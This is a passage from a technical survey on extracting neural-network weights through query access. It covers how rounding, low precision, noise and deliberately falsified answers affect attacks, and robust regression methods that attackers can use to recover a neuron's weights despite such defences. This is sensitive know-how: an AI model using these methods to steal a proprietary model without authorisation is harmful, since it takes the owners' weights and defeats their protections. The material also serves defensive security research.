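| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
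| 8 | 0.008 | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The abstract reports success in every test at N = 18 or more, but one of the six runs at N = 18 failed. It also calls N ≤ 18 safe for the service, while the discussion puts the limit at N ≤ 16. One run still succeeded at N = 16, and the finest rounding at which all six runs failed was N = 14.

To count as a success, the adapted attack only has to produce a copy whose average error is less than half the average size of the output. The best copies at N = 32 had errors of about 0.01%, but a copy of a larger network, 80-40-1, was off by 12% even at that setting. These errors are in the copies' outputs, and Noman and colleagues don't report how close the recovered weights were. The attack on the larger network took 7.7 million queries, or about 2,300 per parameter, compared with about 30 per parameter for the largest network in the 2020 experiments.

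### Is 16 bits a real barrier?

Noman and colleagues attribute the failures at N = 16 to the fact that a window wide enough to span enough rounding steps no longer fits inside one region. Changing the attack's settings, such as the number of lines and points, didn't help, and neither did extra queries. On the 80-40-1 network, the attack used 31.5 million queries at N = 16, and its copy was still off by 68%.

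One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. In a single run on a network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1), the copy was off by about 12% at N = 32, N = 16 and N = 8. The rounding step is nearly 17 million times larger at N = 8 than at N = 32, yet the error barely changed, so something other than rounding must have caused most of it. This run also contradicts their conclusion that neither attack works at N = 8.

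An attacker can estimate the slope more accurately by using bisection to find the points where the rounded answer changes. The bound s/(2R) applies only to estimates from one pair of answers. With s = 1, the example's answer changes from 15 to 16 at x₁ = 0.70833, where the true output is 15.5, and from 16 to 17 at x₁ = 0.79167, where it is 16.5. The true output rises by 1 over a distance of 0.08333, so the slope is 12. About 17 queries locate each point to within 10⁻⁶, which gives the slope to within 0.0003. The best single pair in the earlier table guaranteed the slope only to within 0.42.

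This needs a service that accepts inputs with many digits and a region that contains two such points, but the region has to span only about two steps instead of 64. Noman and colleagues describe these jumps, but their slope formula uses only the number of steps between two answers, so their limit of 16 to 18 bits applies to that formula and not to every possible attack. A hard label is an even coarser answer, and Ito and colleagues recovered small trained networks from labels alone, though they needed millions of queries per parameter.

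### Rounded probabilities

Models without hidden layers have no boundaries to cross, so an attacker can spread the queries widely, which reduces the effect of rounding. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested their attack on softmax models with rounded class probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the attack less accurate, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

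The attacker's choice of queries affects accuracy here too, because converting a probability back to w·x + b magnifies errors when the probability is near 0 or 1. In the logistic version of neuron A, the query (1, 0) returns 0.9525741, which converts to 3. Rounding the probability to five decimals changes the result to 2.9999, and rounding it to two decimals changes it to 2.944. If w·x + b were 7, the probability would round to 1.00 at two decimals, which doesn't convert to a finite number.

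Rounding worked better against decision trees, which Tramèr and colleagues copied by using each returned probability to identify a path through the tree. When the probabilities were rounded to three or four decimals, different paths often had the same probability, which severely weakened the attack on most of the trees.

### Limited precision inside the network

Even without deliberate rounding, the number format sets a step size between the numbers it can represent. This step grows with the size of the number (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*). In the 16-bit format FP16, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, and numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. A small term can therefore vanish in a sum. Adding either 0.002 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, so an attacker can't tell from that sum which one the network added.

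A network rounds at every operation, so the error in its final answer can be larger than half a rounding step. Qaiss and colleagues write that the polynomial-time query attacks rely on high precision, typically 64 bits, and don't apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they studied. Other methods can work on 16-bit models, since Zheng and colleagues recovered 16-bit transformer blocks by fitting widely spaced answers.

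Using more digits in the attacker's calculations avoids adding further errors, but it doesn't restore digits that the service never returned. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Xu, Zhang and Wang of how taking differences and then solving linear equations can amplify rounding errors. Liu and colleagues cite the same work for its study of raw-output attacks at finite precision.

These errors matter more in deep networks because they can grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that, even with 64-bit answers, rounding left errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's recovered weights. The error grew to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which could make the third impossible to recover, so they refined each layer before moving on. Limited precision also kept Canales-Martínez and colleagues from using arbitrarily small steps to recover signs, so they checked that the output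 was still linear over each step to make sure that no neuron had switched.

### When limited precision helps the attacker

Low precision can also create new features for an attacker to find. Privacy-preserving inference lets customers use a model without showing the service their input or seeing the weights. Many systems that do this store numbers in fixed-point form, as whole multiples of a small unit, and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. A value that is too large wraps around to the other end of the range. If the range runs from −8 to 8, 7.9 stays 7.9 but 8.1 becomes −7.9.

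Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that this wraparound makes the output jump, even in networks with smooth activation functions. Each jump reveals where an internal value reaches the end of its range, much as a critical point reveals where a ReLU neuron's w·x + b is zero. The jump can be far larger than the rounding error, which makes it easier to detect.

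The attack recovered all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activation functions, including networks whose layers get wider, at much lower precision than earlier methods needed. It depends on values wrapping around, so a service could try to prevent it by using a larger range or limiting its inputs.

### Repeating a query

If a service adds fresh random noise to each answer, the attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Averaging n answers divides the typical error by √n, so 100 repetitions make it ten times smaller. A narrow window requires many more repetitions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the attacker wants a slope with a typical error of 0.01. The attacker must query each end of the window about 500,000 times if R = 0.0001, but only once if R = 0.1. Doubling the window reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of queries.

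Averaging repeated answers to the same query does not reduce ordinary rounding error. If the true output is 16.3, a service that rounds to whole numbers returns 16 every time, and the average is 16. The attacker has to query different points in the same region, where the rounding errors differ and partly cancel.

Stochastic rounding chooses between the two nearest values at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. For a true value of 16.3, it would return 16 with probability 70% and 17 with probability 30%. This makes a single answer less reliable, but averaging repeated answers reveals the digits that ordinary rounding hides. After 10,000 repetitions, the average is typically off by about 0.005. Noman and colleagues suggest stochastic rounding as a possible defence but note that it changes only how many queries an attacker needs. They think rounding would work better combined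 with limits on the number of queries, since their attack uses so many.

### Fitting many answers at once

An attacker who has more answers than unknowns can combine the answers by least squares. Suppose the attacker queries the example network at x₁ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with x₂ = 0. The true outputs are 8.2, 11.8, 15.4, 19 and 22.6, and a service that rounds to whole numbers returns 8, 12, 15, 19 and 23. The best-fitting line has a slope of 12.33, close to the true 12. Rounding makes some answers too high and others too low, but never by more than half a rounding step.

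If the last answer is 123 instead of 23, the slope of the best-fitting line rises to 79. The fit squares each error, so an error of 100 counts as much as 40,000 errors of 0.5, and the line tilts towards the false answer and fits the four good ones less closely. Extra queries help if the false answers occur at random, because their effects on the slope then tend to cancel, but the improvement is slow. If a random one in five answers is too high by 100, the attacker needs roughly 19,000 times as many queries as with rounding alone to get an equally accurate slope. If the false answers depend on the query, for example if they all come from queries at one end of the range, the slope can stay wrong however many queries the attacker sends. To handle false answers, the attacker needs a method that limits how much any one answer can affect the result.

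## Linear regression when a fraction of the answers is wrong

While every query stays inside a neuron's active region, its answers are linear, and an attacker who receives some false answers faces a standard regression problem. (The region where the neuron returns zero needs other methods.) The equations are

y = Xw + e.

Each row of X is a query with a 1 added at the end. The vector w lists the weights and the offset, y lists the answers, and e lists the errors. There are m queries and d unknowns, now counting the offset, so neuron A from the earlier examples, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1), has d = 3. Only k of the m errors are nonzero, but those k can be any size. The attacker knows X and y but not which answers are false.

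### The limit for any method

Suppose the queries are in general position, so that any d rows of X are linearly independent. Two different weight vectors then agree on at most d − 1 queries and disagree on at least m − d + 1. If both could explain the answers with at most k false answers each, then every query on which they disagree would have to be false for one or the other, so they could disagree on at most 2k. This is impossible if 2k ≤ m − d. The answers therefore determine w whenever

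k ≤ (m − d)/2.

For neuron A and seven queries, the limit is (7 − 3)/2 = 2 false answers. The table shows an adversary trying to pass off the rival neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) as the true one:

| Query | Neuron A | Rival | Returned, two false | Returned, three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
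| (2, 3) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

With two false answers, A matches five of the seven and the rival matches four. No other rival can match more than four, because a rival can match at most two correct answers and the two false ones. With three false answers, the rival matches five and A only four, so an attacker who picks the best match picks the wrong neuron.

With Gaussian random queries, an attacker can in principle recover all of w despite up to (m − d)/2 false answers. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* that with even one more false answer, the attacker can't be certain of any weight or any weighted sum of the weights. Repeating queries can still reveal part of w, because a majority vote protects any query sent more than 2k times. To withstand two false answers this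 way, the attacker would send three queries five times each, or 15 in total instead of seven, and the vote would fail against persistent corruption.

If a fraction η of the answers is corrupted, the attacker needs at least d/(1 − 2η) queries, which is 1.25d for η = 10% and 5d for η = 40%. At η = 50%, no number of queries is enough. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) point out in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* that an adaptive adversary can then answer half of the queries using a different weight vector, and no algorithm can tell which half is true.

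Finding w can be hard even when the answers determine it. With seven queries, the attacker can solve the equations for all 35 sets of three and keep the solution that matches the most answers. Larger problems have far too many sets to try them all. Trying random sets works only if at least one of them contains no false answers. With η = 10%, about one set in 38,000 is free of false answers for 100 unknowns, and about one in 10³⁶ for 785. Finding the weights that match the most answers is NP-hard in general, so practical methods solve an easier minimisation problem and tolerate fewer false answers.

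### L1 regression

L1 regression minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead of their squares. Linear programming can do this efficiently. Least squares gave a slope of 79 instead of 12 on the previous section's five answers (8, 12, 15, 19 and a false 123). The lines that minimise the sum of the absolute errors have slopes between 12.2 and 13.3.

To see when the method works, compare the true weights w with a candidate w + h. On a correct answer, w has no error and the candidate has an error of |xᵢ·h|. On a false answer, the candidate's error can be smaller than that of w, but by at most |xᵢ·h|. Moving from w to w + h therefore adds the sum of |xᵢ·h| over the correct answers and saves at most the sum over the false ones. L1 regression returns exactly w if, for every direction h,

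Σ |xᵢ·h| over the false answers < ½ Σ |xᵢ·h| over all the answers.

This condition depends on which queries received the false answers, not on the sizes of the errors. In the table, the rival differs from the true neuron A by h = (−1, 2, 0), and the values of |xᵢ·h| are 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 3, which add up to 12. The two false answers, at (1, 2) and (2, 3), account for 7 of the 12. A has a total error of 7 and the rival only 5, so L1 regression does not return A, even though two false answers are within the limit for any method. If only the answer at (2, 3) is false, the condition holds in every direction, and L1 regression recovers A however large the error.

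For many Gaussian queries, the condition gives a single threshold. If h has length one, the values xᵢ·h are standard Gaussian numbers. An adaptive adversary does the most damage by falsifying the answers for which |xᵢ·h| is largest, say above a cut-off t. Their share of the sum is

∫ₜ^∞ z·e^(−z²/2) dz / ∫₀^∞ z·e^(−z²/2) dz = e^(−t²/2).

This reaches one half at t = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.177. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1.177 in absolute value with probability 0.239, so L1 regression tolerates up to about 23.9% false answers. The calculation leaves out the offset, but including it doesn't lower the threshold, because adding a constant to every xᵢ·h makes their sizes more even. The attacker can keep the queries in the active region by centring them on a point well inside it and reducing their spread.

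Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, proved the same threshold for a finite number of queries. If η is below 0.239 by a margin of ε, then with high probability a single set of queries, of size proportional to d/ε², is enough to recover every weight vector under every choice of false answers. If the other answers contain small errors, such as rounding, the error in the weights is at most a constant times the average small error, divided by ε. Above the threshold, an adversary can replace the largest answers with zeros, which gives w = 0 a smaller L1 error than the true weights. Karmalkar and Price note that Dwork, McSherry and Talwar found the same threshold in 2007 while studying privacy.

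The threshold is less than half of the 50% limit. Minimising the sum of the absolute errors, each raised to a power below one, moves the threshold closer to 50% as the power approaches zero, but that problem seems to be NP-hard in general. In 2019 Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm works for every fraction η of wrong answers below 50%.

The attacker can raise the threshold slightly by choosing the queries. With two weights and no offset, queries spaced evenly around a circle give a threshold of one third, because none is much longer than the rest. With many weights the gain disappears, because xᵢ·h is nearly Gaussian even for queries spread over a sphere.

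If most of the weights are zero, as they are for a convolutional neuron, the attacker needs fewer queries. For s nonzero weights, Karmalkar and Price proved that a number of queries proportional to s·log(d/s) is enough, at the same threshold, if the attacker also limits the sum of the absolute weights. The algorithm in *Robust Sparse Signal Recovery with Outliers* (Xu, Li and Zheng, 2026) minimises the absolute errors while keeping only the largest weights, and allows one more nonzero weight in each round. It doesn't need s as an input. Xu, Li and Zheng proved that it finds the exact weights in round s, with high probability, if the nonzero weights have similar sizes.

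### Discarding the answers that fit worst

Another approach is to throw out suspicious answers. Legendre recommended this in 1805, when he introduced least squares. Bhatia and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called TORRENT, which repeats three steps:

1. Fit the weights by least squares to the answers it has kept, which at the start are all of them.
2. Calculate the error of every answer, including those it has discarded.
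3. Keep the fraction 1 − β with the smallest errors.

The attacker sets β to at least the corruption fraction. For example, with the five answers 8, 12, 15, 19 and 123 and β = 20%, the first fit has a slope of 79. The false answer, 123, has the largest error, 40.2, while the correct answer 19 has an error of 40.1. TORRENT discards the false answer, and the next fit has a slope of 12.

The margin was narrow because the false answer lies at the end of the line, where it pulls the fit towards itself. If the service returns −77 instead of 123, the correct answer 19 has a larger error than the false one, 39.9 against 39.8. TORRENT then discards 19, keeps −77 and settles on a slope of −73. L1 regression gives a slope between 10 and 11.7 on the same answers.

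Bhatia and colleagues proved that TORRENT recovers the exact weights, even against an adaptive adversary, under a condition like the one for L1 regression but with squares in place of absolute values. For Gaussian queries, they showed that the condition holds if β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%. The number of queries only has to be proportional to d, and the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. With very many Gaussian queries, the condition holds up to about 5%, so the proof's loose constants account for part of the difference between 1.5% and L1 regression's 23.9%. Squaring accounts for more of the difference, because it gives the largest values of |xᵢ·h| more influence.

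In experiments, TORRENT tolerated far more false answers. On a problem with 50,000 unknowns and about 40% false answers, a faster variant recovered the weights more than 20 times as fast as the best L1 solver tested. With sparse weights, another variant succeeded with up to 70% false answers, while the L1 solver failed above 50%. Unlike plain L1 regression, that solver minimised a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights and the errors.

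These results don't contradict the 50% limit, because the researchers falsified answers at random positions and by random amounts. In a harder test with a single weight of 100, Karmalkar and Price set the largest answers to zero. L1 regression recovered the weight up to its threshold of 23.9%. TORRENT failed at a smaller fraction, though still above 1/65. L1 regression is therefore the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know how the service chooses its false answers.

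### Errors chosen without seeing the queries

The adversary in the table had to know the queries. At the last three queries, its errors of 3, 4 and 3 equal −x₁ + 2x₂, so the false answers all fit the same rival. An oblivious adversary chooses the errors without knowing the queries and can't make the false answers fit the same rival, so the attacker can succeed even when most answers are false.

Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression*, proved this for an algorithm similar to TORRENT. They showed that a fixed rule for discarding answers can get stuck when many are false, so their algorithm varies its cut-off at random in each round. As the number of queries grows, its estimate approaches the true weights, even if the share η of false answers slowly tends to one. If the correct answers have random noise of size σ, the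 error is about σ/(1 − η)·√(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. With 90% false answers, the attacker therefore needs about 100 times as many queries as with none for the same error.

If the correct answers are exact, the attacker should need fewer examples. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues report in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) that about d/(1 − η) random examples are enough in principle, because these contain about d correct answers. The best known efficient algorithms need about d/(1 − η)². For d = 100 and 99% false answers, that is a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also proved that efficient algorithms using only approximate averages need at least about √d/(1 − η)² examples, which is lower than the known algorithms' requirement by a factor of √d. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of algorithm,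 or attackers who choose their queries.

These guarantees apply to models without an offset, and a neuron's offset is easier to falsify than its weights. Suppose a service increases 60% of neuron A's answers by 10, choosing which ones regardless of the query. The attacker can still find the weights (2, −1). But 60% of the answers fit an offset of 11 and only 40% fit the true offset of 1, and the attacker can't tell from the answers which group is correct.

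### Adaptive corruption combined with noise

L1 regression completely removes the effect of false answers if their fraction is below its threshold and the other answers are exact. If the other answers have Gaussian noise of size σ, an adaptive adversary can hide false answers among them. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2026 paper on adaptive corruption, the error of L1 regression is then about σ·(√(d/m) + η) when η is small. More queries reduce only the first term.

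They also proved that a better estimate exists if every answer has the same chance η of being false. For each direction, their estimator uses only the queries far out in that direction, because a fixed error in an answer changes the slope less when the query is farther away. The second term becomes ση/√log(mη²/d), which tends to zero very slowly as the number of queries grows. With η = 0.1 and a million queries per unknown, it is only about three times smaller than before, ignoring constants. The estimator also has to search all directions, which is infeasible for large d. The same paper gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better than an error proportional to ση.

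That evidence is for inputs drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution. An attacker who chooses the queries can spread them ten times as widely. This makes the error of ordinary L1 regression ten times smaller, as long as the queries stay in a region where the output is linear.

### When at least half of the answers are false

Once an adaptive adversary controls half of the answers, the attacker can at best find a short list of candidates that includes one close to the true weights. This problem is called list-decodable regression. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the rest could come from three other sets of weights, each producing one quarter, so the list may need four entries.

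Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, and *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) independently reached a similar result. When a fraction α of the answers is correct, the length of the list is proportional to 1/α and does not depend on the number of unknowns, d. The running time for Gaussian inputs is (d/α)^O(1/α⁸). This is polynomial in d for any fixed α, but for α = 1/4 the exponent is a constant times 65,536, so the algorithm is too slow to use in practice.

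Karmalkar and colleagues also showed that a short list is impossible for some inputs. Suppose a service accepts only strings of zeros and ones, the attacker sends such strings at random, and the true function returns the first digit. If the adversary flips each answer with probability one half, every answer is a coin toss. The same would happen if the function returned any other digit, so all d candidates fit equally well. Gaussian inputs avoid this problem because two different weight vectors almost never give the same answer to a Gaussian input.

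*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) suggests that much of the running time is unavoidable. According to *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022), these lower bounds suggest that a sub-exponential running time may be impossible. The 2022 paper therefore adds the assumption that the answers come in groups that are either entirely good or possibly all false. This could apply if a model ran on several servers and an adversary controlled most of them. The minimum group size for the 2022 method grows in proportion to 1/α. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) looks for efficient algorithms that work with much smaller groups.

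### Why corrupted inputs are a different problem

Much of the research on robust regression also lets the adversary change the inputs, for example by inserting false records into a dataset. L1 regression can't handle this. Suppose the true slope is 12, and the data contain 1,000 correct records with Gaussian inputs and one false record with input 1,000,000 and answer 0. A slope of 12 has a total error of 12 million, all from the false record. A slope of zero has a total error of about 9,600, so L1 regression returns zero.

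Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*, note that methods for false answers don't seem to extend to false inputs. Their method improves the weights step by step, replacing the ordinary average in each step with one that resists outliers. Methods that tolerate false inputs can need many more examples. For Gaussian inputs with unknown correlations, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes an earlier efficient algorithm that uses about d²/η² examples, up to logarithmic factors. That is more than 60 million for d = 785 and η = 0.1.

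A model extraction attacker avoids this problem by keeping a record of the queries. Even if the service secretly changes some queries before they reach the model, the attacker can treat the results as wrong answers to the original queries. Deeper layers are the exception, because the attacker knows their inputs only as accurately as it has recovered the earlier layers.

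## Fitting one neuron to random examples with corrupted labels

An attacker who has only random examples can't keep every input in the neuron's active region, so the guarantees for linear regression no longer apply. The attacker has to fit the whole function max(0, w·x + b), which is harder than fitting a linear function.

One reason is that a few false answers can hide the neuron. A neuron whose weight vector has length one and whose offset is −3 is active on 0.135% of Gaussian inputs. If an adversary replaces those answers with zeros, the attacker trying to recover the weights can't tell the neuron from one that always outputs zero. L1 regression for a linear function, by comparison, tolerates 23.9% false answers.

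Correct answers from the inactive region don't help much either, because a vast range of weights and offsets would also give zero there.

Fitting a ReLU neuron is also harder. Suppose the neuron has one weight and no offset, and the attacker knows that the input 1 returns 1. A guess w has the squared error (max(0, w) − 1)². This equals 1 for every negative w, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, has no slope to follow there. The error is also not convex. It is 1 at w = −1, 1 at w = 0 and 0 at w = 1, while a convex function's value at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends, which here is 1/2. The absolute error has the same values at these three points, so it isn't convex either, and linear programming can't solve L1 regression for a ReLU neuron as it can for a linear function.

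### When chance decides which answers the adversary can change

Under Massart noise, each answer is open to the adversary with probability at most η, which is below one half. The adversary sees all the examples and may replace the open answers with any values or leave them alone. The open answers are chosen at random, so the adversary can't single out the active region. With η = 10%, at most about one in ten answers in the active region is open, however rarely the neuron is active.

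Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos (2022), in *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise*, gave an efficient algorithm that recovers the exact weights of a neuron without an offset, for any η below one half. The answers that the adversary leaves alone must be exact, and the inputs must meet two conditions:

- Every half of the input space, cut by a plane through the origin, contains at least a fraction λ of the inputs.
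- Within each half, no plane through the origin contains more than a fraction 1 − ρ of the inputs.

Exact recovery is impossible without conditions like these. If one half contained no inputs, a neuron active only there would always return zero, and the attacker couldn't tell w from 2w. If all the active inputs lay in one plane, the part of w perpendicular to that plane would never affect an answer.

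The algorithm needs about d³/(ρλ²(1 − 2η)²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, and succeeds with probability at least 90%. Raising η from 10% to 40% multiplies this number by 16. The usual trick of appending a 1 to every input doesn't extend the theorem to neurons with offsets, because a neuron with zero weights and a negative offset is never active, which breaks the first condition.

The algorithm builds on L1 regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors. If the attacker had many answers to the same query, more than half would be correct, so the median, which minimises this sum, would be correct too. For a ReLU neuron, the attacker can't minimise the sum directly but can use its slope to rule out weights. The attacker starts with a large region that contains the true weights and guesses its centre. Among the queries on which the guess is active, the attacker adds the query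 x where the guess's output is above the answer and subtracts x where it is below. The true weights lie on the side of the guess opposite to this total, so the attacker discards the other side and repeats the step with the smaller region that remains. The search stops when a guess matches at least half of the answers.

For example, suppose the true weights are (2, −1) and the guess is (1, 1):

| Query | True answer | Guess | Contribution |
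|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −(1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | +(0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | +(1, 1) |

The total is (0, 2), so the attacker correctly concludes that the second weight is below 1. If the service returns 0 instead of 2 for the first query, the total becomes (2, 2), and the attacker concludes that the weights add up to less than 2. This is also correct, since they add up to 1. A false answer of −1,000 would have the same effect as 0, because only the sign of the error counts.

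A false answer to a very long input could still outweigh many correct answers to short ones. Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos therefore apply a linear transformation that spreads the inputs evenly over all directions, then divide each transformed input and its answer by the input's new length. Correct answers stay correct because both are divided by the same positive number. The researchers repeat both steps for each guess, because the set of active queries changes with the guess. In a test with 30 inputs, where the adversary could falsify the answers to distant inputs with probability 40%, the rescaling made gradient descent considerably more accurate.

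They suspected that learning under Massart noise would be computationally hard for arbitrary inputs. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a proof about algorithms that use only approximate averages over the examples. For some input distributions, no efficient algorithm of this kind comes close to the best neuron's error, even when that error is almost zero.

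### Errors that don't depend on the query

As with linear regression, an attacker can cope with many more false answers if the corruption is oblivious. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved this in *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (2023) for neurons whose activation function never decreases and has a slope of at most one, such as ReLU. The oblivious error has to be zero only with some small probability α, so 99% of the answers can be false, and every answer can also contain Gaussian noise. The inputs can have any distribution inside a ball. For any required accuracy, the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs, 1/α and the other parameters.

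The algorithm adds and subtracts inputs as the Massart algorithm does, but it uses all the queries, including those on which the guess is inactive. Suppose the error is zero with probability 1% and is otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative. Comparing the guess with the answer then correctly shows whether the guess is too high at least 50.5% of the time, and this small majority is enough over many examples. If positive and negative errors are not equally likely, the attacker must correct for the imbalance. The attacker doesn't know its size, so they try a range of values and collect candidate neurons from every run.

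The attacker then discards candidates for which the errors in the answers would depend on the query. Suppose neuron A is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and the service adds 10 to a random 60% of its answers. If A were linear, the attacker couldn't tell whether the offset was 1 or 11. With the max, the rival candidate is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 11). Where A is active, the rival matches 60% of the answers, and none of the answers is higher than its output. Where A is inactive, the service returns 0 or 10 and the rival outputs less than 10, so 60% of the answers are higher. Oblivious errors can't produce this difference, so the attacker rejects the rival.

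This test needs inputs on both sides of the boundary. If nearly all the inputs activated A, the rival's output would equal A's plus 10 almost everywhere. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably choose between such candidates without a very large number of examples. In these cases, their algorithm returns a list of candidates that includes one closely matching the neuron's true outputs. This is a stronger guarantee than a good fit to the corrupted answers.

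### What O(opt) + ε says about the weights

In the agnostic model, the learner only has to reach an error of at most C·opt + ε for some constant C. Whether this bound determines the weights depends on opt and on how often the neuron is active.

Take Gaussian inputs and a neuron whose weight vector has length one. Suppose every answer contains a random error of standard deviation s, so opt is s²/2. A copy's error is then s²/2 plus half the mean squared difference between its outputs and the neuron's. With C = 4 and a negligible ε, the guarantee allows the following:

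| Offset | Active fraction | s | opt | Example of an allowed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.005 | weight direction wrong by 14 degrees |
| 0 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | weight direction wrong by 1.4 degrees |
| −3 | 0.135% | 0.01 | 0.00005 | the constant function zero |

In the last row, the constant function zero has an error of about 0.00015, which is three times opt, so it meets the guarantee without revealing anything about the weight direction. Random errors average out, so a good algorithm would do better than the table's figures, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

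An adversary can also make the direction impossible to determine. Suppose two neurons without offsets have weight vectors 60 degrees apart, and the service returns the average of their outputs. Each neuron then has an error of about 0.049. The attacker can't tell which of the two the service is running, however many examples the service returns.

### Limits on efficient algorithms

There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error of at most C·opt + ε, for any constant C, without assumptions about the inputs. *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives such evidence even for algorithms that may output any function, not only a neuron.

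Their result rests on an assumption about K-XOR formulas. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, had used this assumption for neurons that output only active or inactive. A K-XOR formula has n unknowns, each +1 or −1, and a list of constraints that each fix the product of K unknowns, such as z₁·z₄·z₇ = −1 for K = 3. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random list from one in which some assignment satisfies all but a fixed fraction of the constraints. If some assignment satisfied every constraint, Gaussian elimination could find one.

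A single neuron can almost reproduce these products if its inputs include products of several unknowns. The product of K signs depends only on their sum, and a polynomial inside the ReLU can match the product when the sum is close to zero, as it usually is. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products, so it can be written as w·x. An algorithm that came within a constant factor of opt could therefore distinguish the two kinds of list. The inputs in this proof depend heavily on each other, unlike Gaussian inputs.

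The published support for the K-XOR assumption dates from 2022 or earlier. The best efficient algorithm known then needed about n^(K/2) constraints. For large K, that is far more than the assumption allows. The same paper proves, without any such assumption, that algorithms using only approximate averages can't reach a constant factor, so that result would hold even if someone found a faster algorithm for K-XOR.

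With Gaussian inputs, efficient algorithms can reach a constant multiple of opt, but reaching opt + ε is hard for small ε. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) that reaching opt + ε takes at least about d^((1/ε)^c) steps for some constant c > 0, until ε is so small that the bound becomes nearly exponential in d. The best known algorithm has a running time of the same form.

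In the hard examples, parallel stripes divide the input space, and the answers alternate between +1 and −1 from one stripe to the next. If LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell these answers from coin tosses without knowing the direction of the stripes. But one ReLU neuron fits the stripes slightly better than any neuron fits coin tosses, so an algorithm that reached opt + ε could detect the stripes. A constant multiple of opt is easy to reach on these examples, because the constant function zero does almost as well as the best neuron.

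The proof assumes that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(n^β) for any β below 1, where n is the length of the secret list. This is stronger than the usual LWE assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The stronger assumption still stands, since the lattice results that CIRG assessed include no better attack on unstructured systems.

### How gradient descent reaches a constant multiple of opt

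In *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022) proved that, for well-behaved inputs, gradient descent on the squared error reaches an error of O(opt) + ε, even though the squared error is not convex. Essentially every point where the descent can stop meets this bound. For ReLU, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, up to powers of log(1/ε).

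Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, extended this to many more distributions by minimising a convex function instead. For one example with input x and answer y, it is

½·max(0, w·x)² − y·(w·x).

Its gradient is (max(0, w·x) − y)·x, which is nonzero when the guess is inactive and the answer is positive. In the earlier example, where the input 1 returns 1, the function has slope −1 at every negative w, so gradient descent moves towards the minimum at w = 1.

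With correct answers, this function is sharp, meaning that it rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from the best weights. The correct answers therefore pull harder towards the best weights as the distance δ grows, while the push from the false answers has a fixed limit. For a neuron without an offset and Gaussian inputs, the pull is about δ/2 close to the best weights. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the false answers can push back with a strength of at most 0.01. The descent therefore continues until δ is about 0.02, or an angle of about one degree for a weight vector of length one. In general, it stops at a distance proportional to √opt, so the squared error is proportional to opt.

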